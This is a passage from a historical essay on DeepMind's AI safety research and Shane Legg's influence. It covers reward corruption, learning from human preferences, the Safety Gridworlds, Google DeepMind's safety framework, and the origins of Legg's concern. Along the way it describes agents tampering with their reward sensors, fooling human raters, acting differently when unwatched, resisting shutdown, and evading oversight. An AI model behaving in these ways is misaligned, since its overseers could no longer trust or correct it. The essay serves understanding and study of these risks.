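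The team therefore assumed that at most $q$ of the states are corrupt and looked for ways to limit the damage. One way was to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, as when a person comments on the shower from the kitchen. If the agent gets reports on each state from at least $2q+1$ different states, the honest reports always outnumber the false ones, so three reports are enough when one state is corrupt.

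The other method is to make the agent optimise less hard. A "quantiliser", an idea from Jessica Taylor of MIRI, picks at random among all the good options and does not insist on the best. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of states is corrupt and that true rewards are spread evenly enough for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states to have observed rewards of $\delta$ or more. An agent that chooses among those states at random can expect a true reward of at least

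$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{x}{1-\delta}\right)$$

which is largest when $\delta = 1-\sqrt{x}$ and then equals $(1-\sqrt{x})^2$. If 1 state in 100 is corrupt, the agent should choose among states that appear to be worth 0.9 or more. At least 10 states qualify, at most one of them is a fake, and the expected true reward is at least 0.81. An ordinary reward-maximiser that finds the fake may get nothing at all.

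Four of the five authors had worked on AIXI, an agent with this weakness, but the proofs use ordinary Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Their weak point is the assumption about how rare corruption is. A capable agent can *make* new corrupt states by learning many ways to tamper with its sensor, and then the fraction $x$ no longer stays small.

### Learning what people want

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) became by far the most influential of the four. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote it with their colleague Tom Brown and with Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind. (Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005, and that they had talked about AGI safety on and off.)

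Many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a reward. The team's solution was to have the computer learn the reward from human choices. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give each moment a score $\hat r$ that explains the choices, on the assumption that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

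$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total scores of the clips. If the totals differ by 1, the person should prefer the better clip 73% of the time; if they differ by 2, 88%. Meanwhile the agent practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\hat r$ as its reward. New clips of its behaviour go back to the person, so the score improves as the agent does.

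A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward for a backflip. The team also tried the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, hiding the score from the agent and using 5,500 human comparisons per game, with varied results. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better than one that could see the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars. In Q\*bert, it failed to finish the first level, partly because people found the short clips confusing.

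People had to keep judging new behaviour throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons in advance, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and produced endless identical rallies. In a more worrying failure that OpenAI described in a blog post, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The method teaches an agent to do whatever people approve of, which is not the same as what is good for them when they can't properly see what the agent is doing.

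None of this requires universal AI theory. Leike and Legg came from Hutter's circle, but the probability formula comes from old statistical work on ranking, and the rest is deep learning. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, and it was an important part of ChatGPT. Because a safety technique helped create the most successful AI product up to that time, it is hard to divide DeepMind's research into safety and capabilities.

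### Eight small tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic, Krakovna and five DeepMind colleagues, including Everitt, Orseau and Legg, turns eight safety problems into simple computer games on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In each game the agent sees a reward, and in several of them the researchers also keep a hidden performance score that reflects what they really want.

One game tests for side effects. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest route leaves the box in a corner, from which nobody can move it. Only the hidden score, not the reward, takes the box into account. In another game, a supervisor who is present half of the time punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, and the test is whether the agent also avoids the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. In a third, the agent earns reward for every tomato in a garden that looks watered, and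 it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket on its head. In a fourth, the agent can drink whisky, which gives it a small reward but makes most of its later moves random.

The team trained A2C and Rainbow, two of the best reinforcement learning agents of the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. In the games with a hidden score, the agents learned to collect the reward in ways the researchers didn't want.

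Those games deliberately left something out of the reward, in this case the box, because the designers of a real system can also forget to include it. A critic can call the test unfair, since the agents did exactly what they were rewarded for, but it shows that good learning algorithms do not make up for the omission by themselves. It is harder to say whether success in a tiny game would mean anything, because a programmer could easily add a rule about boxes and corners that solves this problem and no other.

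| Paper | Authors who had worked on universal AI | Where it uses that theory |
|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Orseau | One result, on idealised agents |
| *Corrupted Reward Channel* | Everitt, Orseau, Hutter, Legg | Nowhere in the main proofs |
| *Human Preferences* | Leike, Legg | Nowhere |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg | Nowhere |

The scale of all this was small. The longest author list has eight names, at a time when DeepMind employed several hundred people.

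### Did DeepMind speed up the race?

Legg's rule had been to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, and DeepMind was a way to be close to that AGI when it was built. The obvious objection is that an AGI company also makes AGI arrive sooner and encourages others to start their own companies.

The founding of OpenAI is the best evidence for the objection. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google would have had a strong AI group even without DeepMind, but Musk and Altman's fear of Google had a lot to do with its purchase of DeepMind, which Musk had tried to prevent. OpenAI's first announced backers included Musk and Thiel, who had both invested in DeepMind, and Hoffman, who had been at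 the meeting at SpaceX.

Altman reasoned much as Legg did: somebody will build advanced AI, so it had better be somebody careful. Anyone who accepts this argument but doubts that the others are careful has a reason to found another laboratory, as Amodei did in 2021 when he and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The argument can be sound for each founder and still leave everyone with less time before advanced AI is built.

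In 2023, Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Legg said he didn't know and that it was hard to judge. He hoped that DeepMind, as an AGI company, had given safety some credibility by talking openly about the danger, hiring people to work on it and publishing their papers. He conceded that "we have accelerated capabilities", and mentioned AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and changed some people's minds about AI. But he pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that drew a lot of investment into the field. He also thought that much of what DeepMind did would have happened before long anyway, since researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea.

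That last argument applies to safety as well, though Legg applied it only to capabilities. If several people tend to have the same good idea at about the same time, others would also have thought of interruptible agents and learning from preferences, and DeepMind deserves less credit for them. Legg could reply that in 2013 hundreds of people wanted to make AI more capable and hardly any wanted to make it safe, so one more employer made a bigger difference to safety. His story about the part-time researcher supports this.

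The disagreement depends on how much DeepMind sped up AGI and whether safety research grew enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose that AGI would have arrived in 20 years and DeepMind made it arrive in 18. Safety researchers would have to do over 11% more work each year to make up for the lost two years, which a field of a few dozen people could easily manage by growing. If DeepMind and the companies that followed it shortened the wait from 20 years to 10, the work done each year would have to double. This calculation treats all years as equally useful, but Legg had always thought that researchers would learn most at the end, when they had a real design to study. Nobody knows how much DeepMind shortened the wait, as Legg said.

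### Where Google DeepMind stands now

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of more than a hundred pages. Rohin Shah is the first of its thirty authors, who also include Legg, Everitt and Krakovna. The paper is about a machine that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks, and it treats it as plausible that such a machine will arrive by 2030.

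Shah and colleagues divide the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (when an AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend), honest mistakes, and harms that arise from many people and systems interacting. They concentrate on the first two. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone, which builds directly on the 2017 work on preferences. For the second, they assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting what it can reach and having other systems watch what it does.

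This is far from the mathematical proof of safety that Yudkowsky had asked for, and close to what Legg argued for in 2008 and 2009. The plan calls for methods that fit current machine learning and can be put to use quickly if AGI comes early. It also assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jumps in ability unless more computing power or effort explains them. This matters because the defences are to be tested on weaker models first. The leap to a supercomputer in Legg's Halloween scenario is compatible with the assumption, since the extra computing power would explain it, but it would leave the plan very little time to work.

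Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for its own models. Google DeepMind lists four versions, the first from May 2024 and the latest, version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. When Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version, they called it the most comprehensive yet. The framework names "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. These levels cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Testers look for signs that a model is approaching a level. If the model reaches one, the company must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

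Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. One addresses the danger that Legg's thesis left unexplained. A model reaches this level when it can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

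A model reaches the highest level for AI research when it can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost. At that level, the company recommends very strong protection against theft, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it. Several other rules depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, and it may accept a lower level of security if that matches what others apply to similar models. Each exception is reasonable by itself, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, their standards will all fall to the level of the least careful one.

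The deployment safeguards apply to release and to risky internal use, not to further development, so the company can keep training a model whose safeguards it considers inadequate. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the framework, whose section on governance is one paragraph long, doesn't say who that is. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. The founders had spent six years trying to get outsiders a share in this kind of decision.

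Critics have already accused Google of breaking a simpler promise, to report on its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without such a report, which critics called a breach of commitments it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its word "inaccurate". It then published a six-page report, which the governance expert Kevin Bankston called "meager" (Fortune, 2025). The commitments were voluntary, and Google faced no consequence beyond bad publicity.

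The company was more cautious with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it held the model back from the public and restricted access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the following month, runs to more than 90 pages and includes tests by outside groups and a long chapter on loss of control. Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although the model was automating parts of the work with people still involved.

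The framework makes that finding less reassuring than it sounds. It says a model reaches the acceleration level once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster, so Google can confirm this only after it has happened. For earlier warning, Google relies on alert thresholds that it sets itself and may change.

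## How much of DeepMind's concern with safety came from Lugano

Legg wrote his warning about superintelligence at a Swiss institute two years before he co-founded DeepMind. It is therefore tempting to say that the company's concern with safety came from Lugano. That could mean any of three things:

1. Legg became worried because of universal AI, the theory he studied there.
2. Researchers from IDSIA shared the worry and took it to London.
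3. Legg brought the worry to DeepMind, wherever he had got it.

If the theory made Legg worry, he should have started worrying after he learned it and used it in his warnings, and other experts on it should have tended to worry too. If IDSIA's researchers brought the concern to DeepMind, some of them besides Legg should have worked on safety or argued for it in the company's first years. If Legg brought it, he should have been worried before 2010, and the early safety work should trace back to him. Proof that Hassabis or Suleyman already held the same views before meeting him would count against this last explanation.

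### Schmidhuber and Hutter

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sat on Legg's dissertation committee, knew the theory as well as almost anybody. In the June 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, XiXiDu (2011) put much the same questions to him as to Legg. Asked how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe people out, Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." But he thought it highly probable that, over the next few decades, a human-level AI would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, because some of his group's work, including the self-rewriting Gödel machine, seemed "almost there".

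He thought that attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for a self-improving machine that accepts any goal, many users would give it goals that conflict with other people's. The machines would then compete for physical resources, and some goals would help them multiply more than others. He wrote that the survivors would define "in hindsight" which values are "good".

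Legg agreed with much of this. He also expected somebody to build the machine whatever the theorists did, and thought it hopeless to wait for a proof. He concluded that people should make the first one as safe as they could, and he called AI the biggest risk of the century. Schmidhuber, who expected faster self-improvement than Legg did, did not draw that conclusion. One reader of *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* was shocked that he had missed the obvious next step of not publishing the recipe. Another pointed out that a machine able to improve itself in hours might take over before it had any competitors.

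Schmidhuber's view seems to have lasted. In May 2023, the same month that Hassabis and Legg signed the statement about extinction, Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should not fear it. He has spent his career promoting this kind of machine, so he had a reason to sound relaxed. But Legg had a similar reason in 2011, when he was running an AGI company, and he still named AI as the greatest danger.

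Hutter, who invented AIXI, seems to have begun working on safety between about 2009 and 2014, after Legg's thesis. In a talk from about 2024, transcribed in the forum post *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he said that his work on AIXI went back over 25 years and his work on safety perhaps 10 to 15. But he had already remarked, in a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book that Legg had named, that very intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He added that this was a problem with any successful AI and not specific to AIXI.

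Hutter also has a stake in the story. The University of Adelaide's *AIML Special Presentation* (2025) lists him as a senior researcher at DeepMind and describes his books as the first sound and complete theory of superintelligent machines. He would gain by saying that the theory had revealed the danger from the start, so the later date he gives makes his account easier to believe.

### What the theory can show about danger

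Hutter and his students have since found quite a lot in the theory, including a result about how an agent values its own death. A dead agent receives no more rewards, which AIXI's mathematics treats as a reward of zero forever. Suppose an agent can live for ten more cycles and earn 0.7 in each, live for ten and earn 0.5 in each, or die at once. The options are worth 7, 5 and 0, so it chooses the first. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the two ways of living worth −3 and −5. Their order is unchanged, but death is still worth 0 and is now the best option.

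Hutter suggests using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards does its best while it is too weak to end its own existence, and ends it once it becomes capable enough. The designers don't have to build a separate tripwire that the agent might disable. But people may switch the agent back on. An agent that expects this has a reason to stop them, and a very capable one might do so violently.

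In another of his designs, the agent tries to maximize only the reward it receives before its human operator opens the door of a sealed room, so it gains nothing by acquiring power outside.

He has also used the theory to argue that the danger is severe. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a 2022 article in The Conversation, he and Michael Cohen of Oxford describe an agent that sees its reward as a number through a camera. They argue that it would try to make sure the camera shows a 1 forever. There would always be some remaining threat to the camera, such as an asteroid or human interference. If each doubling of the energy spent on protection halves the risk, the risk falls from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and never reaches zero. An agent with no other goal would therefore always have a reason to take more energy, which people need to live. The argument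 depends on several assumptions, including that the agent can interfere with its own feedback and that humans can't stop it.

The last chapter of Legg's thesis lacks this mechanism. By 2000 the AIXI equation contained everything needed to derive it, but Hutter worked it out long after other people had begun to worry about AI safety, and Legg's 2008 warning hardly uses the equation. The theory has been most useful to researchers who were already asking about safety.

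People could also reach the same point without it. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who became a DeepMind investor, about SIAI. The two went on to argue by email about an AI that only answers questions (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Karnofsky imagined a computer that works out the consequences of different actions and reports them without acting. Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, because someone only has to connect it to a trivial "master" program with a goal, such as one that keeps asking the AI what to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps gives directions but doesn't drive the car unless somebody connects the two, which he thought neither easy nor tempting.

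Tallinn's predictor with a master program closely resembles AIXI in structure. But he said he first learned of the problem from SIAI, and he did not mention AIXI. The idea may have reached him indirectly through SIAI, which had one of Hutter's papers on its list of core readings. Karnofsky accepted that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world.

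Three researchers at one institute are a small sample, but Schmidhuber's answers show that someone can know the theory thoroughly, expect superintelligence soon, and still not treat the danger as a reason to act.

### What Legg was reading in 1999

The order of events is harder to establish, because most of the early dates come from Legg's memory.

| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
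| 1997 | Writes a master's thesis on Solomonoff's theory of prediction | The thesis itself |
| 1999 | Begins forecasting human-level AI for 2025 | Blog post, 2009 |
| About 2001 | Forms the same belief after reading Kurzweil | Interview, October 2023 |
| 2003 | Starts his doctorate at IDSIA | Biography from 2010 |
| About 2003 | Begins thinking about AGI safety | Talk, December 2023 |
| 2006 | Argues on his blog that nobody can prove an AI Friendly | Readers' later accounts |
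| 2008 | Warns of the danger in his thesis | The thesis itself |

Legg learned Solomonoff's theory, then forecast a date for AGI, and then went to Switzerland. Lugano therefore can't have been the source of his belief that powerful AI was coming. According to TIME, he went there because of the forecast.

It is less clear when he began to worry. In *System Two Safety* (Legg 2023), he told safety researchers that he had been thinking about the subject for "20 years or something or other", which would mean since 2003, the year he arrived at IDSIA. But his two dates for the Kurzweil forecast are about two years apart, and he was surer of those. If his memory of the safety date is no better, he could have started in 2001, as a software engineer, or in 2005, when he had been studying AIXI for a while. He was also speaking to people who would respect an early start, so if the 20-year figure is wrong,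 it is more likely to be too high than too low.

Legg's reading around 1999 could have worried him by itself. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is mostly hopeful, but it discusses how people might lose control to machines. In April 2000 Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and wrote that he had become alarmed after Kurzweil gave him a draft of the book. Legg's thesis mentions Joy, so Legg knew of the warning by 2008, though nobody has shown that he read the essay when it came out.

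At the time, Legg was working in New York for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind, which was trying to build a thinking machine. Goertzel knew many of the people who discussed the singularity. He has an interest in this part of the story, since it makes him an early influence on a famous company, but Legg's suggestion of the term "AGI" shows that the two stayed in touch. Goertzel himself probably did not frighten Legg, since in 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", that an AGI without proven safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. But anyone around Goertzel who followed these discussions would have met people who believed something similar.

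So Legg could have become worried before Lugano, through a book and acquaintances unconnected to Hutter, or during his first years at IDSIA. His first known piece on the subject, from 2006, points to an outside influence because it attacks Friendly AI, which was Yudkowsky's idea. The argument he tried to use against it came from his doctoral research.

### What the theory did give him

The theory affected Legg's views on what to do about the danger. His theorems on prediction led him to expect progress to come from experiment, which was one reason he would not wait for a proof of safety. The theory also affected the plan for safe AGI that he described in 2023, in his December talk and to Patel.

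Legg thinks a capable system will be too powerful to contain, so its makers have to give it good values. He compares a language model that answers at once to a person who blurts out the first thing that comes to mind. Training on human feedback improves those first reactions, but he doubts it can make them reliable, because there are too many situations to correct one by one. He wants the system to stop, list its options, predict what each would lead to, judge the results by ethical principles that society has chosen, and take the best option. People would check its reasoning as it went. When he presented this idea in a talk, he called it "the obvious thing" and invited the audience to tell him why it was a terrible idea.

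Legg's plan has the same structure as AIXI. Both predict the consequences of each action, search through the options and pick the one with the highest value. Legg replaces AIXI's reward, a number that a clever agent might take control of, with a judgment about right and wrong. He had described AIXI earlier in the same interview, so he may well have had it in mind. But he explained the plan with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and engineers had built programs that plan ahead since the 1950s.

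Patel objected that people worry less about a superintelligence failing to understand ethics than about it understanding ethics perfectly well and wanting something else. Legg replied that its makers have to specify the principles and keep checking that it follows them. Patel then asked whether rewarding the system for appearing ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and thought that inspecting the system's reasoning would be more robust. Inspection helps only if the reasoning people can read determines what the system does.

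### The people from IDSIA

Hardly anyone from IDSIA except Legg seems to have brought a concern with safety to London in the early years. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, who helped build the Atari agent, wrote none of DeepMind's best-known early safety papers. If they worried about safety in private, they left little trace of it.

The best evidence for a link is a 2011 paper by Mark Ring, then at IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist whom Legg thanks in his thesis. They imagined giving AIXI-like agents a "delusion box" that could change whatever the agents saw. An agent built to maximize reward would use the box to show itself the maximum. An agent built only to predict correctly would also use it, because it could make its observations easy to predict. An agent built to learn about the world would leave the box alone, because it could learn nothing from its own illusions.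 Orseau was at DeepMind by 2016, when he and Stuart Armstrong published their paper on interruptible agents. This connects IDSIA to DeepMind's safety research, but only about six years after the company was founded.

Hutter's students are a second link between Lugano and DeepMind's safety work. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt both did their doctorates with him at the Australian National University in Canberra, where he had moved in 2006. They joined a safety effort that Legg was already leading. According to TIME, Legg recruited Hutter, his old supervisor, in 2019, after both students had joined, so by then the company was bringing in universal AI researchers.

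### The other sources

SIAI and Yudkowsky were probably the strongest outside influence on Legg's concern with safety. The best evidence is Legg's thesis, which calls SIAI perhaps the leading organisation on the subject. He wrote that in 2008, before he had a company or a reputation to protect. He won SIAI's prize only after the defence, though he may have hoped for it earlier. He had disputed the idea of provable friendliness since 2006, and by autumn 2008 he was arguing with Yudkowsky at length about strategy. He rejected SIAI's plan but adopted much of its account of the problem.

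Other AGI researchers were listening as well. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, had urged an Oxford conference to heed Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn was making SIAI's case to a charity evaluator and edited the transcript himself, so he chose his best examples. On the same call, Dario Amodei, who later wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences with Legg and others, said the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. So someone could later do important safety research without accepting SIAI's framework.

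Hassabis is the hardest to assess. If he already feared AI before he met Legg, Legg matters much less. But his earliest known remarks about the danger, on Mars and the Manhattan Project, date from after they had started working together, and both became public years later. Mallaby, who reports them, relied heavily on interviews with Hassabis, who has run the company since it began and has good reason to say that he took the risks seriously from the start. The claim may still be true, because he had thought about AGI for years before 2009 and had probably wondered what could go wrong.

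Suleyman's concern clearly had its own origin. He had worked on a helpline and on human rights policy before he worked in AI, and of DeepMind's leaders he was the keenest to have an ethics board. He cared mostly about who would control the technology and whom it would harm. In 2023 interviews, he recalled that the founders had promised in their 2010 business plan to build AGI safely and ethically. By then he had left to start a competing company and was promoting a book about containing dangerous technology. If he remembers correctly, the promise is as old as the company, but his account doesn't show which founder put it in the plan.

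Investors came too late to have started DeepMind's concern with safety. Peter Thiel, who paid for the first round, feared slow progress more than catastrophe. In May 2011 Tallinn, by contrast, put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how he counted, and said the world needed many more, commercial or not. He also expected neuroscientists and AGI start-ups to make the discoveries that might overtake SIAI's work, and DeepMind fit both descriptions. His fund first invested in the second round. He could have pressed the founders to ask Google for an ethics board in 2013, when he sat on DeepMind's own board, but Legg had already given a public warning before the founders met Tallinn as an investor.

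The remaining possible influence is Nick Bostrom, and his earlier articles are a more plausible source than his book *Superintelligence*. Legg named Bostrom in the thesis and, in March 2010, gave a talk at the Oxford Martin School, to which Bostrom's institute belonged. *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, after Legg had made his first safety hire in about 2013 and Google had announced the purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. The book made the danger respectable, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter soon after it appeared. It may have helped the safety team to grow, since recruits no longer had to worry as much about their careers.

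### DeepMind without Legg

Hassabis would probably have started an AGI company anyway. According to Hodson, he was already looking for an investor in the summer of 2009. The company might have had trouble raising money, because the founders met Thiel at SIAI's conference and Legg was the one with ties there. But Hassabis was persuasive and had a famous game to his credit, so he might have found investors another way.

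The ethics board and the ban on military use would probably have come about without Legg too. Suleyman wanted the board, Tallinn and Musk were worried about AI, and Hassabis had something to lose if Google misused his work. Olson's account of the later fight for independence covers all three founders. The main issue was control of the company, which mattered to Suleyman and Hassabis for their own reasons.

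When several people want the same thing, removing one of them makes less difference than his enthusiasm suggests. Suppose that Legg, Suleyman and the investors each had an independent, even chance of getting the founders to insist on an ethics board. The chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. Without Legg it would still be 75%. But they talked to each other, and Legg may have persuaded some of the others, so the calculation could understate his effect.

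DeepMind's technical safety research probably depended more on Legg. In 2013 few people were willing to do such work, so someone had to believe in the subject enough to look for them and understand enough of the mathematics to judge them. Suleyman was not a scientist, and Hassabis had a company to run. DeepMind later set up a group called Ethics & Society, which in 2017 began to study matters such as fairness and accountability. Without Legg, the company might well have had that group but done no research on off switches or corrupted rewards until other laboratories had made the subject fashionable.

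Numenta, a company that Legg's thesis mentions, offers a rough comparison. Jeff Hawkins co-founded it in 2005 to build intelligent machines on the principles of the neocortex, a scientific plan that resembled the one Hassabis presented in 2010. Hawkins considered the dangers too, and in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* he concluded that intelligent machines did not in themselves threaten human existence. A founder who wants to build AGI from neuroscience can therefore come to either view, and Hassabis might have come to Hawkins's view if he had been around different people, though two founders are too few to show how likely that was.

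Legg also influenced whom the company hired for other work. He told TIME that he would often raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to "see how they react to it", since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. She joined in 2018, so her account is evidence of what Legg did then, not at the founding. But he was describing a habit, and if he already had it in 2011, when the company was small, each interview would have mattered much more.

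Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman seems to have said publicly what DeepMind would have done about safety without Legg. Legg declined to guess when Patel asked him a similar question.

### How strong each claim is

The theory of universal AI probably didn't make Legg worry. Schmidhuber knew the theory and was not alarmed, Hutter turned to safety later than Legg did, and Legg barely used it in his own warning. It did shape his opinion of which remedies would work. The evidence most likely to change this conclusion is in what he wrote between 1999 and 2005, such as emails from Webmind, posts to mailing lists and his application to IDSIA. If he was cheerful about AI until he had worked through Hutter's equations, the theory would look much more important. A single worried email from 2000 would nearly settle that the theory was not the source of his concern.

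As far as the public evidence shows, IDSIA's researchers did not bring the concern with safety to London in DeepMind's first years. They did to some extent from 2016, when Orseau and former students of Hutter were writing safety papers, though most of them came from Canberra. This assessment could easily change if Legg's first safety hire was Orseau. Legg has said that the hire had already published on the subject, but he didn't give a name. Few people had done so by 2013, and Orseau was one of them.

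There is good evidence that Legg was the source of DeepMind's technical safety research and of the founders' early awareness of the danger. He is the only one of the three founders with a public warning from before 2010, and he led the safety work and helped write most of its best-known early papers. The agreements with Google may also have come from his concern, but the evidence for that is weaker because Suleyman and some of the investors wanted similar things. The 2010 business plan and its drafts would show whether the plan covered safety and who wrote that part. Letters or notes by Hassabis from before 2009 could show that he was worried before he met Legg. The negotiating papers for the sale to Google, which neither company has published, should record which founders asked for what.
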